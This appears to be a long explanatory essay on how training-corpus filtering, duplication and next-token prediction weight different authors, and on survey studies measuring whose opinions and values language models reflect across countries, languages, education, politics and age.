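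Even among the texts with real features of AAL, the judges thought 51% were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of these looked machine-written, and others came from company accounts borrowing the style, as in "Ball out by clicking the link below". A model trained on such text may learn to imitate an advertiser's idea of how Black Americans talk. About 12% of the AAL documents in C4 shared a run of eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. The judges agreed well on whether a native speaker had written a text. They also rated about a quarter of the texts as stereotypical, but they agreed on this no more often than chance would produce, so that figure deserves little weight.

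C4's developers removed every page containing a word from a list of obscene and sexual terms. Based on the counts in *Data Caricatures*, this reduced the whole corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, or by about 8%, and the African American Language (AAL) documents from 447,032 to 280,604, or by 37%.

Newer filters are mostly classifiers, and 13 of the 16 that Deas and colleagues tested gave African American Language (AAL) lower scores than the English associated with white Americans. But 11 of the 16 scored transcripts of natural conversation in AAL higher than tweets and lyrics. Few such transcripts are online, so better filters alone would add little natural AAL to a corpus.

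### Copies, repeats and mixtures

Deduplication reduces the weight of text that many sites reproduce, such as wire stories, press releases and lyrics. It leaves in comments that were posted only once, so it usually helps obscure writers relative to syndicated ones.

Copies also build up over time, because the crawler may save the same page in dozens of archives. The Olmo team deleted duplicates across all the archives it used. Guilherme Penedo and colleagues (2024) deleted them only within each archive when building FineWeb, Hugging Face's corpus of 15 trillion tokens, because this produced better models in their tests. A page that stays online for ten years can therefore appear many times in FineWeb. This probably favours universities, companies and other owners of long-lived sites.

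After removing duplicate pages, developers may repeat the ones that score highly for quality. In the Olmo team's example, the top 5% of pages by quality score appeared seven times. Suppose 10% of software engineers' pages and 2% of home inspectors' pages fall in that top 5%. For every 100 pages each profession wrote, the training data would include 70 copies of engineers' pages and 14 of inspectors' pages from the top 5% alone.

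Mixing then sets the proportions between sources and topics. Ettinger and colleagues had about 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text and chose a mix of about 6 trillion, including repeats, most of it from web pages and academic PDFs. The team set topic proportions by how well small models did on test tasks, so the choice of tasks gave science extra weight without anyone having to decide whether scientists deserved more weight than home inspectors.

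The documentation for *Dolma* (2024) lists public-domain books among its sources, but Olmo 3's pretraining mix has no separate source of books. Leaving out old books, which are mostly by men, may slightly reduce the skew toward male writers, but leaving out recent ones would increase it.

### Sites that block crawlers

A website can use a small file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. Compliance is voluntary, but Common Crawl respects these requests. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues examined about 14,000 domains that supply AI training data. Between 2023 and 2024, new restrictions in robots.txt files put at least 5% of the tokens in C4 off limits. For tokens from C4's most important and actively maintained sources, the figure was at least 28%. When the researchers counted restrictions in sites' terms of service, 45% of C4 was off limits.

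That count is more than two years old, and the current figure is probably higher. Publishers have also sent legal requests to Common Crawl, which now lists all of these requests in a public registry. The size of the archives doesn't indicate how many sites refuse, because the crawler can always replace the missing pages with pages from sites that allow it. Each archive from August 2025 to November 2026 held between 1.97 and 2.61 billion pages.

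New crawls seem to be losing professional journalism fastest. Richard Fletcher (2024) of the Reuters Institute found that 48% of the most widely used news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers at the end of 2023. The share was 79% in the United States and 20% in Mexico and Poland, so blocking may make the news in new crawls somewhat less American. Reddit has blocked most crawlers since 2024 but licenses its users' posts to Google and OpenAI, which gives those companies forum text that open projects can no longer collect.

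In each case the site's owner decides. The bus driver in Leeds can't keep a comment out of future crawls if the newspaper allows them, or contribute it if the newspaper blocks them. Blocking doesn't remove text from the archives Common Crawl has already published, so a developer who uses them still gets the older text.

### Text that models write

Language models now produce some of the text that crawlers collect. Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 archives and estimated that in August 2026 about 24% of pages with usable text contained AI-generated or AI-edited writing. The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025.

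Software that detects AI writing makes mistakes in both directions. The researchers estimated the error rates from labelled examples and from pages that predate ChatGPT, then corrected for them. The corrected estimate is still about 2% for December 2021, when hardly anyone published AI writing, so the increase of 21.7 percentage points since then is slightly more reliable. The estimate includes human essays polished by a chatbot as well as pages written entirely by one. It also covers only one archive, and a corpus built from many years of archives will have a lower share of AI writing.

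Model-written text is unevenly spread, appearing on 32.8% of English-only pages and 17.0% of pages with no English. The share was 29.5% among .com sites and about 6% among .edu and .gov sites. It was 27.5% among the least connected sites, which include small businesses and personal pages, and 11.6% among the most connected. Model-written text is thus most common on the small sites that give a crawl most of its variety of writers. Quality filters may not remove it. Olmo 3's classifier, which was trained partly on chat transcripts, may well give high scores to pages that read like a chatbot's answers.

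Developers also add model-written text on purpose. *Nemotron-CC* (Dan Su and colleagues at Nvidia, 2024) describes a corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion (30%) were synthetic. Microsoft's Phi-4, from the same month, was trained on a mixture that included 40% synthetic text and another 15% rewritten web pages. These are some of the clearest published figures, but they are two years old, and the leading companies rarely disclose theirs.

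Whether using model-written text removes human authors depends on how developers make the text. If a model writes a textbook chapter from a topic heading, the chapter isn't based on any particular person's page, and people contribute only through the corpus and ratings that trained the model. Rephrasing, however, starts from a page someone wrote. The Nvidia team had a model rewrite low-scoring pages in the style of Wikipedia, which kept material a filter might have thrown away.

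A rewrite preserves an author's facts better than the author's manner or stance. Suppose the driver had written, "Eleven years I've driven this route, and I'm sick of sitting behind Range Rovers. Get them out." An encyclopedic version might read, "Private cars delay buses in central Leeds, and some residents support closing it to them." This version keeps the complaint and the proposal but drops the driver's job and anger, and it turns a demand into a report of what some residents think. Rewriting dialect can also lose meaning. In AAL, "He be driving" means that he drives regularly, which is lost if a model "corrects" it to "He is driving."

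When one model rewrites millions of pages, it applies its own habits to all of them. The original writers still influence what a model trained on the rewritten pages learns about the world, but they have less influence on what it learns about how people talk and argue.

### The case for filtering

Developers filter training text because doing so makes better models. Penedo and colleagues trained two models of the same size, one on FineWeb and one on FineWeb-Edu, its educational subset. With FineWeb-Edu, the score rose from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. *OLMoE* (2024) reports a similar gain after its developers replaced much of an older Dolma mix with more heavily filtered web text, but no consistent improvement from adding Reddit posts.

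These tests reward some kinds of writing more than others. The *OLMoE* paper attributes the gain to how the filtered text's developers chose their methods, using experiments that targeted MMLU and similar tests. An exam in law and chemistry can show that textbook-like pages are useful, but not whether a model has become worse at understanding a quilter or a speaker of AAL. *Data Caricatures* estimates that the share of AAL documents in FineWeb-Edu is about a thirtieth of that in FineWeb.

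Filters also remove material that almost nobody wants in a corpus. Spammers can easily produce any number of pages, so without filtering their text would take up a larger share of the corpus and everyone else's a smaller one. Even C4's crude word list partly worked, since the judges found fewer inappropriate and stereotypical texts in the filtered version than in the unfiltered one. Lucy and colleagues also point out that some writers would rather be left out.

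An unfiltered corpus wouldn't be neutral either, because crawlers collect more from well-linked sites and the web has a disproportionate amount of English. This is a good argument for filtering, but it does little to justify any particular filter. A developer can delete spam without ranking game developers' pages above home inspectors' pages, for example by comparing pages only with others on the same topic. Testing for English by paragraph instead of by page would keep the English half of a bilingual page from Taipei.

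## How does next-token prediction weigh authors?

Next-token prediction gives more weight to authors who write more, although the training code doesn't assign a weight to any author. The weighting comes from the loss, which a model reduces by matching how often each continuation appears in the corpus. Prolific authors supply more of those appearances.

### From the loss to a weighted average

Take a context *c*, such as "closing the centre to cars would be a". Suppose it occurs *N(c)* times in the corpus, and the token *x* comes next in *N(c, x)* of those places. The training loss adds up −ln *p* over every position in the corpus, so this context contributes

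$$L_c = -\sum_x N(c,x)\,\ln p(x \mid c)$$

If a model assigns "disaster" a probability of 0.7, the word's frequency in the corpus, its average loss on the 1,000 Leeds comments is 0.611. A probability of 0.5 raises the average to 0.693. A probability of 0.9 raises it to 0.765, because each of the 300 comments that say "relief" then has a loss of 2.3.

The same holds for any context. Write *q(x|c)* for the corpus frequency, *N(c, x)/N(c)*. Dividing the loss by *N(c)* gives

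$$\frac{L_c}{N(c)} = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The first term, the entropy of the corpus frequencies, doesn't depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from those frequencies. It is zero when the two match exactly and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when *p(x|c)* = *q(x|c)*. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) describes a model that reached this minimum as a fully memorized copy of the data.

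Now suppose that each occurrence of the context has one author. If author *a* wrote *N<sub>a</sub>(c)* of the occurrences and continued with *x* in *N<sub>a</sub>(c, x)* of them, then

$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_a \frac{N_a(c,x)}{N(c)} = \sum_a \underbrace{\frac{N_a(c)}{N(c)}}_{w(a \mid c)} \; \underbrace{\frac{N_a(c,x)}{N_a(c)}}_{p(x \mid a,\,c)}$$

The first factor, *w(a|c)*, is the author weight, the share of the context's occurrences that this author wrote. The second, *p(x|a, c)*, is how often this author continues the context with *x*. The model's ideal prediction is the average of these frequencies across authors, weighted by the author weights.

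Statisticians call such an average a linear opinion pool. Stone (1961) named the method in *The Opinion Pool*, though Dietrich and List (2014) suggest in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that the idea may go back to Laplace. In their example, three climate experts put the probability of an event at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and weighting them equally gives 0.5. Whoever runs the panel can choose the weights, perhaps giving more to the most competent expert, but in a corpus the weights come from the amount of text by each author.

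*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) treats each author in the training data as an agent with its own probability distribution. It proves that the linear pool, a weighted average of these distributions, is the single distribution with the smallest weighted sum of KL divergences from them. It contrasts this with the logarithmic pool, which multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. Suppose 99 of 100 equally prolific authors never follow a certain phrase with an insult, and the hundredth does so half the time. The linear pool gives the insult a probability of 0.5%. The logarithmic pool gives it zero, because any author with some weight can rule out a continuation by never using it. Next-token prediction works like the linear pool, so the 99 authors make the insult rare but can't rule it out.

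Dietrich and List argue that a linear pool can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a good way to find the truth. If several experts with separate evidence all put a probability at 0.9, their combined evidence supports something higher, yet their average is still 0.9. The fairness argument is also hard to apply to a corpus, because it needs weights that someone could defend, and nobody chose the weights that a corpus gives its writers.

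### A hundred writers

Suppose a hundred people have written about whether Leeds should close its centre to cars, and we count only the tokens where a writer answers yes or no. Ten prolific authors wrote 900 such tokens each and said yes in 80% of them. Ninety occasional authors wrote 10 each and said yes in 30% of them.

If everyone had an equal vote, the share of yes would be 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 30%, or 35%. But the ten wrote 9,000 of the 9,900 tokens and the ninety wrote 900. A model that matches the corpus therefore gives yes a probability of

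$$\frac{9{,}000 \times 0.8 + 900 \times 0.3}{9{,}900} \approx 75\%$$

Each prolific author has a weight of 9.1%, and each occasional author has a weight of 0.1%. With these weights, the view that most authors hold becomes the minority view. Such an imbalance is plausible, since a tenth of Wikipedia's editors once supplied 86% of the words that readers saw.

What users read also depends on how the software picks a token from the model's probabilities. If it draws at random in proportion to them, about three answers in four will be yes. If it always picks the likeliest token, a method called greedy decoding, every answer will be yes. The output then reflects neither the ninety authors' doubts nor the 20% of cases in which the prolific authors said no. Many systems fall between these extremes by adjusting a setting called temperature. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales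 them to add up to one, which raises 75% to about 90%, so a majority in the training text can become near-unanimity in the output without any further training.

### Inferring the writer

The 75% applies only when the context gives no hint about who is writing. Suppose that most of the occasional authors are market traders, and that the phrase "my stall" appears just before 50% of their answers but only 1% of the prolific authors' answers. In the corpus, the phrase then comes before 90 answers by the prolific authors and 450 by the occasional ones. If the phrase makes no difference to how anyone within a group answers, the probability of yes after "my stall" is

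$$\frac{90 \times 0.8 + 450 \times 0.3}{540} \approx 38\%$$

| How the answers combine | Weight of the ten | Weight of the ninety | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 10% | 90% | 35% |
| By tokens, no cue | 91% | 9% | 75% |
| By tokens, after "my stall" | 17% | 83% | 38% |

With greedy decoding, the answer is now no every time.

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Before the cue, the odds that one of the ten is writing are 10 to 1, because they wrote ten times as much. The cue is 50 times as common in the traders' text. Multiplying 10/1 by 1/50 gives odds of 1 to 5. In general,

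$$w(a \mid c) \propto \text{tokens by } a \times \text{rate at which } a \text{ writes } c$$

In next-token prediction, how much text an author contributed acts as the starting estimate of how likely they are to be the writer. The context then shifts weight toward authors who tend to write that way, but among them, those who wrote more still count for more.

Dietrich and List discuss the objection that linear pooling can make two things related in the pool even when they are unrelated in every individual's judgment. Within each group in Leeds, "my stall" carries no information about the answer, but in the combined text it predicts a no. This can be a defect in a panel of experts, but it makes a language model's context informative about the writer.

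Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested whether a network would learn to do this without author labels. He generated an artificial encyclopedia with three equally common types of author. A-type authors believed one set of propositions, B-type authors another, and O-type authors everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each of the 10,000 articles contained ten propositions by a single author. Andreas trained a small network on the articles and then had it generate new ones.

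Of the generated articles, 31% were consistent with an A-type author and 33% with a B-type author, while 36% could have come only from an O-type author. These shares are close to the one-third that each type had written. Nearly two-thirds of the generated articles kept to one coherent set of beliefs, whereas a flat average would have mixed A and B propositions in most articles. A simple classifier using the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the author type of new articles with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

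Andreas also describes an experiment on real text, whose writers don't fall into three types. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. One unit in the network came to track whether the reviewer liked the product, and it predicted positive and negative ratings with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at a high or low value changed the sentiment of the reviews the network generated.

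A model can also group sources by how reliable they are. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) tested a model called Alpaca on questions that often attract false answers online. They trained a classifier to predict from the model's internal state, before the model answered, whether its answer would be true. The classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was about 65%, which is better than guessing but far from reliable.

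The researchers then trained Alpaca further on true answers to some of the questions. Its share of true answers to other, factually unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers reduced that share to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia didn't increase it. The most likely explanation is that the extra training changed which kind of source the model imitated, since it couldn't have taught the model the facts needed for the unrelated questions. Part of the gain may have come from learning to answer "no", which is often right because many of the questions contain a false assumption.

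Joshi and colleagues also trained a small model on arithmetic by invented agents, some of whom usually used wrong definitions of the operations. Whichever agent the model was imitating, its internal state contained both the true and the false answer, and the agent's apparent identity determined which one the model gave. The model reliably extended an agent's habits to a new operation only if the truthful agents resembled one another across operations. When different agents were truthful about different operations, the model had no general type of truthful writer to learn.

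### Mixtures of personas

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, apply this account to full-scale base models, which they call persona mixture models. They write the distribution of what people say next as

$$p^*(u \mid c) = \int p^*(u \mid c, z)\, p^*(z \mid c)\, dz$$

where *u* is the next utterance in a conversation and *z* is the hidden state of the speaker, including emotions, beliefs and goals. The integral is a weighted average like the one over authors, but it runs over states of mind instead of named people. One author may pass through many states, and thousands of authors may share one. A trader who writes a single comment therefore gains influence when other traders write similar ones. Someone who writes little and resembles nobody else in the corpus has almost no influence.

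To test how well base models reproduce this mixture, Kang and colleagues had them continue real conversations from Reddit and from two collections of chats with AI systems. They used a score called MAUVE to compare the continuations with what people had written. A score of 1 means that the two sets of texts are statistically indistinguishable. The base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97. Versions trained to follow instructions scored much lower, as one might expect if post-training concentrates the mixture on a single assistant character.

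Another test gave each simulated person a private list of preferences for a day out. In one conversation, the other party opened by asking how the person was. The human and the base model each gave a short, friendly reply, while the instruction-trained model immediately asked for places with outdoor seating.

These results cover only the people who wrote in the test collections, which are all in English. A model that resembles its corpus also resembles people in general only if the corpus is representative, and Kang and colleagues do not say which groups the mixture over- or under-represents. They also find that models have trouble leaving out knowledge that the person being imitated would lack.

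Text pooled from writers who each have consistent preferences can express inconsistent ones. Suppose three equally prolific writers rank ways of getting into Leeds. The first prefers trams, then buses, then cars; the second prefers buses, then cars, then trams; and the third prefers cars, then trams, then buses. In the pooled text, trams beat buses two to one, buses beat cars two to one, and cars beat trams two to one. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports circular preferences of this kind across models and subjects. A combination of several consistent rankings often predicted the models' further choices better than any single ranking did. This fits a mixture, but it doesn't establish that the rankings came from different groups of authors.

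### Voting by writing

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen said that people who write are "voting on the future of the Shoggoth". (The shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, has become a nickname for large language models.) Branwen called tokens the currency of this vote and argued that people who don't write are giving up their role in the future.

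Sampling from a language model most closely resembles the voting rule called random dictatorship, which draws one voter by lot and adopts that voter's choice. Lee and colleagues point out that drawing from a linear pool is equivalent, with each person's chance of being picked equal to their weight. Greedy decoding is closer to majority rule, with tokens as the votes.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves, for its model of how people value an AI system's behaviour, that nobody can get a better result by misreporting their views under a random dictatorship with fixed weights. In a corpus the weights aren't fixed, so a campaigner for car-free streets can gain influence by posting the same honest opinion more often.

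Democratic voting rules usually satisfy anonymity. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) defines this as treating all individuals symmetrically, so that the result stays the same if two voters swap preferences. Next-token prediction on the corpus does not satisfy anonymity. If one prolific author and one occasional author in Leeds swapped opinions but kept writing as much as before, the model's probability of yes would fall from 75% to 71%.

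Copies also add weight. If other sites reposted one trader's 10 tokens until they appeared 90 times, the resulting 900 tokens would give that trader as much influence as a prolific author. Deduplication doesn't stop someone from gaining weight by rewording a comment 90 times. Developers also give an author more weight when they repeat a favoured page in the training data.

People who write nothing have no weight. If the example had 900 more residents who would all say no but never post, the yes vote in a referendum would drop from 35% to 3.5%, while the model's prediction would stay at 75%.

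Authors also don't knowingly vote on a model's answers. The bus driver was arguing with other readers of a news story and had no way of knowing which future questions the comment might affect. There is no fixed electorate either, because whoever writes the prompt partly chooses whose text counts, usually without meaning to. A user who asks about "the war on motorists" gives more weight to people who use that phrase than a user who asks about "low-traffic streets" does.

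Branwen's advice to write more is therefore better for some people than for others. The driver's 200 tokens would be about one part in 30 billion of Olmo 3's final mix, and thousands of other people have written about city traffic. But an author's weight depends on the context, so someone who has written half of everything online about a village's dialect has a weight of about one half when that dialect comes up. Branwen was most concerned about values that nobody has yet put into text. The formula supports that concern, because a view that appears nowhere in the corpus has no author to give it weight.

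### Predicting a view and holding it

When a model gives "yes" a probability of 75%, it is predicting how a text will continue. Unlike a vote, that prediction need not express what anyone wants. Andreas argues that a network trained on authors with incompatible beliefs shouldn't be expected to hold its own belief about any proposition, and that it represents beliefs only for the particular writer it is imitating.

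Lee and colleagues instead treat a high probability as a form of preference. They borrow this idea from active inference, a theory in which an agent acts to bring about the outcomes it predicts. It makes some sense for a system that writes, because the system can produce the tokens it predicts. A base model that usually continues with yes will usually argue for yes, whether or not we call that a preference. But the same model will argue for no when the prompt mentions a market stall. If its probabilities are preferences, they change with the apparent speaker, unlike what people ordinarily mean by someone's values. Lee and colleagues present their personas as parts of a mathematical model that need not correspond to identifiable parts of a network.

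The term *p(x|a, c)* describes what an author writes, and authors often write down views they reject. A fact-checker repeats a rumour to refute it, and a novelist gives a bigot convincing lines. If a reporter who opposes the Leeds closure writes "campaigners say the centre should be closed to cars", the sentence adds to the count for "closed to cars". A model with enough context can learn that such words follow "campaigners say" and treat them as the campaigners' view. It has fewer cues when a page repeats a claim and rejects it only several paragraphs later.

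Kang and colleagues also point out that people write a good deal about what they intend to do, then often do something else. A corpus may contain many resolutions to take the bus but few admissions of having driven. The researchers therefore recommend asking a simulated person what they have just done rather than what they will do.

### How real models depart from the formula

The derivation assumes a model that can match every frequency in the corpus. Izzo tested how close real models come, using the Pythia family, whose training text is public and searchable. He compared the models' next-token probabilities with the corpus frequencies for about 84,000 strings from that text, chosen to include common and rare ones of various lengths. The match was almost perfect for 20% of the sample. The best matches were mostly boilerplate, such as the "A:" that follows a question on a question-and-answer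 page. Agreement generally improved with larger models and more training, and even the largest Pythia model is small by current standards.

Many of the worst matches were strings that occur only once or twice in the corpus. For example, "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" appears once. The formula, taken literally, gives all the weight to that one author and a probability of 100% to whatever word came next. The largest Pythia model more sensibly spread its probability over many words.

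Almost every long passage is unique, so a useful model has to treat similar contexts alike. An author's weight is therefore their share of the text that the model treats as similar to the prompt, and nobody has a formula for that similarity. A trader who wrote "my stall" may influence predictions after "my shop", but how much is hard to say.

The models also did badly on some common strings with many possible continuations. Their predictions were more spread out than the continuations in the corpus, though less so when the string was longer. Izzo's examples are mostly fragments of code and formatting, so they are weak evidence about opinions. A yes-or-no question, with only two main continuations, should be easier to match than an open request for someone's views on traffic.

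Limited capacity can hurt small groups of authors more than large ones. A model stores what it learns in a fixed number of weights, and its loss falls fastest when it uses them for common patterns. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) compares this to packing a knapsack, where each item is either packed or left out. Models could learn almost nothing from a dataset full of facts when its share of the training mix was below a critical level. Above that level, learning began abruptly. The critical level was lower for larger models.

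A community that supplies 0.1% of a corpus may therefore have less than 0.1% of the influence on what a small model learns, and on some subjects it may have none. Facts that only its members write about are the most likely to be lost. Its opinions may be more likely to be learned, since a trader's complaint about lost customers shares most of its vocabulary and reasoning with complaints from shopkeepers in other cities.

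## Whose opinions and values do models express?

Researchers can guess at a model's opinions from the makeup of its corpus, but they can also measure the opinions it expresses. They usually do this by giving the model questions from an opinion survey and finding out which group of people gave the most similar answers.

### Measuring the distance to a group

Suppose a survey asks people in Leeds whether they support closing the city centre to cars, and the answers divide as follows.

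| | Strongly support | Support | Oppose | Strongly oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents under 30 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Residents over 65 | 20% | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Model | 30% | 40% | 20% | 10% |

Researchers get the model's percentages by reading the probability it gives each option, by asking the question many times and counting the answers, or by asking the model to estimate how many people would choose each option.

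They then often calculate the Wasserstein distance, which is the least amount of shifting that turns one row of the table into another. Moving 10% of the model's answers one step, from "support" to "strongly support", reproduces the answers of the under-30s, so that distance is 0.1. In general, for a question with *K* options in order,

$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \left| F_{\text{model}}(k) - F_{\text{group}}(k) \right|$$

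where *F(k)* is the share of answers that fall in the first *k* options. These running totals are 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 for the model and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 for the over-65s, so the distance is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2, or 0.6. Dividing by the largest possible distance, *K* − 1, and subtracting the result from 1 gives an alignment score. The model scores 0.97 with the under-30s and 0.80 with the over-65s. A real study averages such scores over dozens or hundreds of questions.

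A model can also score well without expressing an opinion. If it picked among the four options at random, it would score 0.83 with the under-30s and 0.93 with the over-65s, because the older residents are more evenly divided.

Unlike the first two ways of getting percentages, the third measures how well a model can predict a group's answers. A model that correctly estimates how pensioners would answer may still give quite different answers when asked for its own view.

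### The first comparisons

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) established the method in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They used 1,498 Pew survey questions, which they called OpinionQA, to compare nine models' answers with those of demographic groups in the United States. The same year, Durmus and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA to compare models' answers with those of people in other countries.

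*Which Humans?* (Atari and colleagues, 2023) used the World Values Survey, which has polled people in more than 90 countries since 1981. It concluded that language models align most closely with Western societies, according to MacAndrew's *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* (2026). Tao and colleagues (2024) tested five of OpenAI's GPT models, and all five expressed values resembling those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When told which country to answer for, the later models matched local values more closely for 71% to 81% of countries.

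All of these models are now several generations old.

### Country and national wealth

Newer models show a similar pattern. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compared seven models with people in 64 countries. According to a summary in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026), the models were closest to people in the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland, and furthest from people in Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh.

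Differences within Europe are also large. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) gave questions from the European Social Survey to ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. The survey's 50,116 respondents live in 29 European countries and Israel. The researchers asked each model every question 20 times, took its most frequent answer and scored how close it was to each respondent's answer. The table shows some of the gaps, averaged over the ten models. The last column converts each gap into points on a question with a 0-to-10 scale.

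| Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group | Gap in score | Points out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedes | Bulgarians | 0.090 | 1.0 |
| Protestants | Muslims | 0.051 | 0.6 |
| People most comfortable on their household income | People least comfortable on it | 0.039 | 0.4 |
| Women | Men | 0.010 | 0.1 |

The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria was wider than the gap between any two social groups. To check whether this was because Sweden has more graduates or fewer religious people, the researchers reweighted each country's respondents to have the same mix of education, religion, income and other traits. The differences between countries hardly changed.

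Sweden is Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, so its high score doesn't show which of these traits matters. In *Whose Values Prevail?*, Qi, Papyshev and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the traits by measuring each one for 64 countries and comparing the countries' answers to 47 World Values Survey questions with a model's. Countries that scored higher on any of the five traits tended to match the model more closely. In a regression that included all five, only national income per person and being Western still had a clear effect, and income's was stronger (standardized coefficients of 0.47 and 0.32). East Asian countries and Russia matched the model relatively well, though they aren't Western.

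National wealth therefore seems to predict alignment better than being Western does, but the margin of error on each coefficient is larger than the gap between the two, so their order could easily change with a different set of countries. The researchers also tested only GPT-3.5 Instruct, an old model, because newer ones such as GPT-4 refused more questions and tended to give extreme probabilities. The European study supports a link with wealth in current models, since people with higher incomes scored higher there too.

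Models estimate a country's values much more accurately when the prompt names the country. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, had four models estimate how people in 40 countries would answer World Values Survey questions. They plotted the estimates on a map with two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression values. When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", the estimates were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's real position. Naming the country reduced the error to 0.15 for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.19 for GPT-5.5 and 0.24 for Qwen3.6-Plus.

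The average country is 0.40 units from the centre of this map. A model that placed its unnamed population at the centre would have done better than any of the four, so the population they assume by default isn't a world average. Even when the country was named, every model except Gemini overstated self-expression values, which include tolerance and gender equality. Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were four of the five countries that the models placed least accurately, so the largest errors were not in poor countries.

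The models' answers for a country also tend to be out of date. When the prompt gave no year, the survey that best matched them was, on average, 4.5 to 7.0 years older than the latest one. Old text in the corpus could explain this, but random error would also produce some lag, because answers could match a survey older than the latest one but not a newer one.

A developer's country is a poor guide to its model's answers. Czolgowski and Iyasele tested Google's Gemma, the Polish model Bielik and a small version of the Chinese model Qwen on simulated people from the United States, Poland and China. No model did best on its home country, and Qwen did worst on China. *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite pattern, with Western models putting autonomy first and Chinese models putting harmony first, but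 it is a four-page workshop paper whose summary gives no figures.

Other kinds of question can align models with a different set of countries. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025) had four models vote as delegates on 5,602 United Nations resolutions from 1946 to 2012. All four agreed more with delegations from Latin America and from western and central Africa than with most others. The United States ranked 181st out of 200 delegations in agreement with Gemini. Governments' votes can differ greatly from their citizens' values, but the result is hard to reconcile with a simple claim that models hold American values.

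### The language of the prompt

Models don't seem to simply repeat the views of each language's writers, since a question in Arabic doesn't reliably get an answer typical of Arabic speakers. Liu and colleagues found that changing the language moved answers somewhat toward the views of its speakers, but the shift was modest compared with how much closer the answers already were to Western views. Daryani and colleagues reviewed earlier work and concluded that changing the language doesn't consistently reduce the Western skew, and that naming the country is more effective.

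*Clash of Languages* (2026) compares 16 languages and finds that the language of the prompt changes where a model's neutral point lies on political topics. But no language leans the same way on every topic, and two languages that are far apart on one topic may be close together or reversed on another. The study found no relationship between these differences and the values that speakers of those languages report in surveys, though with only 16 languages it could have missed a moderate one.

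### Education, religion and time online

Of the models' skews, the one toward educated people best fits what is known about the writers of the training text. In the European study, alignment rose with education and jumped between people with master's degrees and those with doctorates. Alignment was also higher for people in white-collar occupations.

Non-religious people matched the models better than religious people did. This may be partly because several questions concern gay rights or gender equality, and most models either support equal rights or refuse to answer. (Whether a model should match people who oppose equal rights is a separate question.) When the researchers used only 21 questions about general values, such as the importance of tradition or adventure, a respondent's country had much less effect on how well most of the models matched them. The apparent size of national differences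 can therefore depend on whether a study asks about policies or principles.

The European data also allow a rough test of the idea that models reflect the views of people who are very active online. People who spent the most time on the internet each day had above-average alignment, and Wightman and colleagues suggest that they may have written more of the training text. But the people who spent the least time online also scored above average, and they can't have written much of it.

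### Politics

Chatbots often score on the left in political questionnaires. Rozado found this for most of the conversational models he tested, while base models were closer to neutral. However, Karlgren (2026) reports in *Forskare* that five of the six models in a Swedish test at Chalmers University of Technology landed in the political centre, while one deviated sharply.

The lean is much smaller when models summarize news than when they answer questionnaires. Zhang and colleagues had four models summarize 1,018 reports from centrist outlets, then measured whether the summaries were closer in wording and content to left-wing or right-wing coverage of the same events. Most summaries were about equally close to both. Gemini's leaned slightly to the right and GPT's slightly to the left, but they differed by only 0.005 on a similarity scale that runs up to 1.

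These results are compatible, because a model may endorse gay adoption on a questionnaire and still summarize a budget vote evenhandedly. "Left-leaning" describes the questionnaire answer reasonably well but poorly predicts how the model will handle political tasks in general.

### Age

Averaged over ten models, alignment was lower with the youngest and oldest Europeans than with people in between. But the models disagreed widely, with some matching younger people better and others older people. Among the simulated people in Czolgowski and Iyasele's study, Bielik did worst on elderly Americans. After the researchers trained it further on its five worst cases, all five improved, but its new worst cases were elderly Chinese people.

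*Unmasking Implicit Bias* (2025) compares a model's ordinary answers with those it gives when told that the people involved belong to a certain group. The answers changed least for middle-aged people, which suggests that models assume people are middle-aged unless told otherwise. The default person was also white, native-born, centrist and atheist, but could be either male or female.

### Gender

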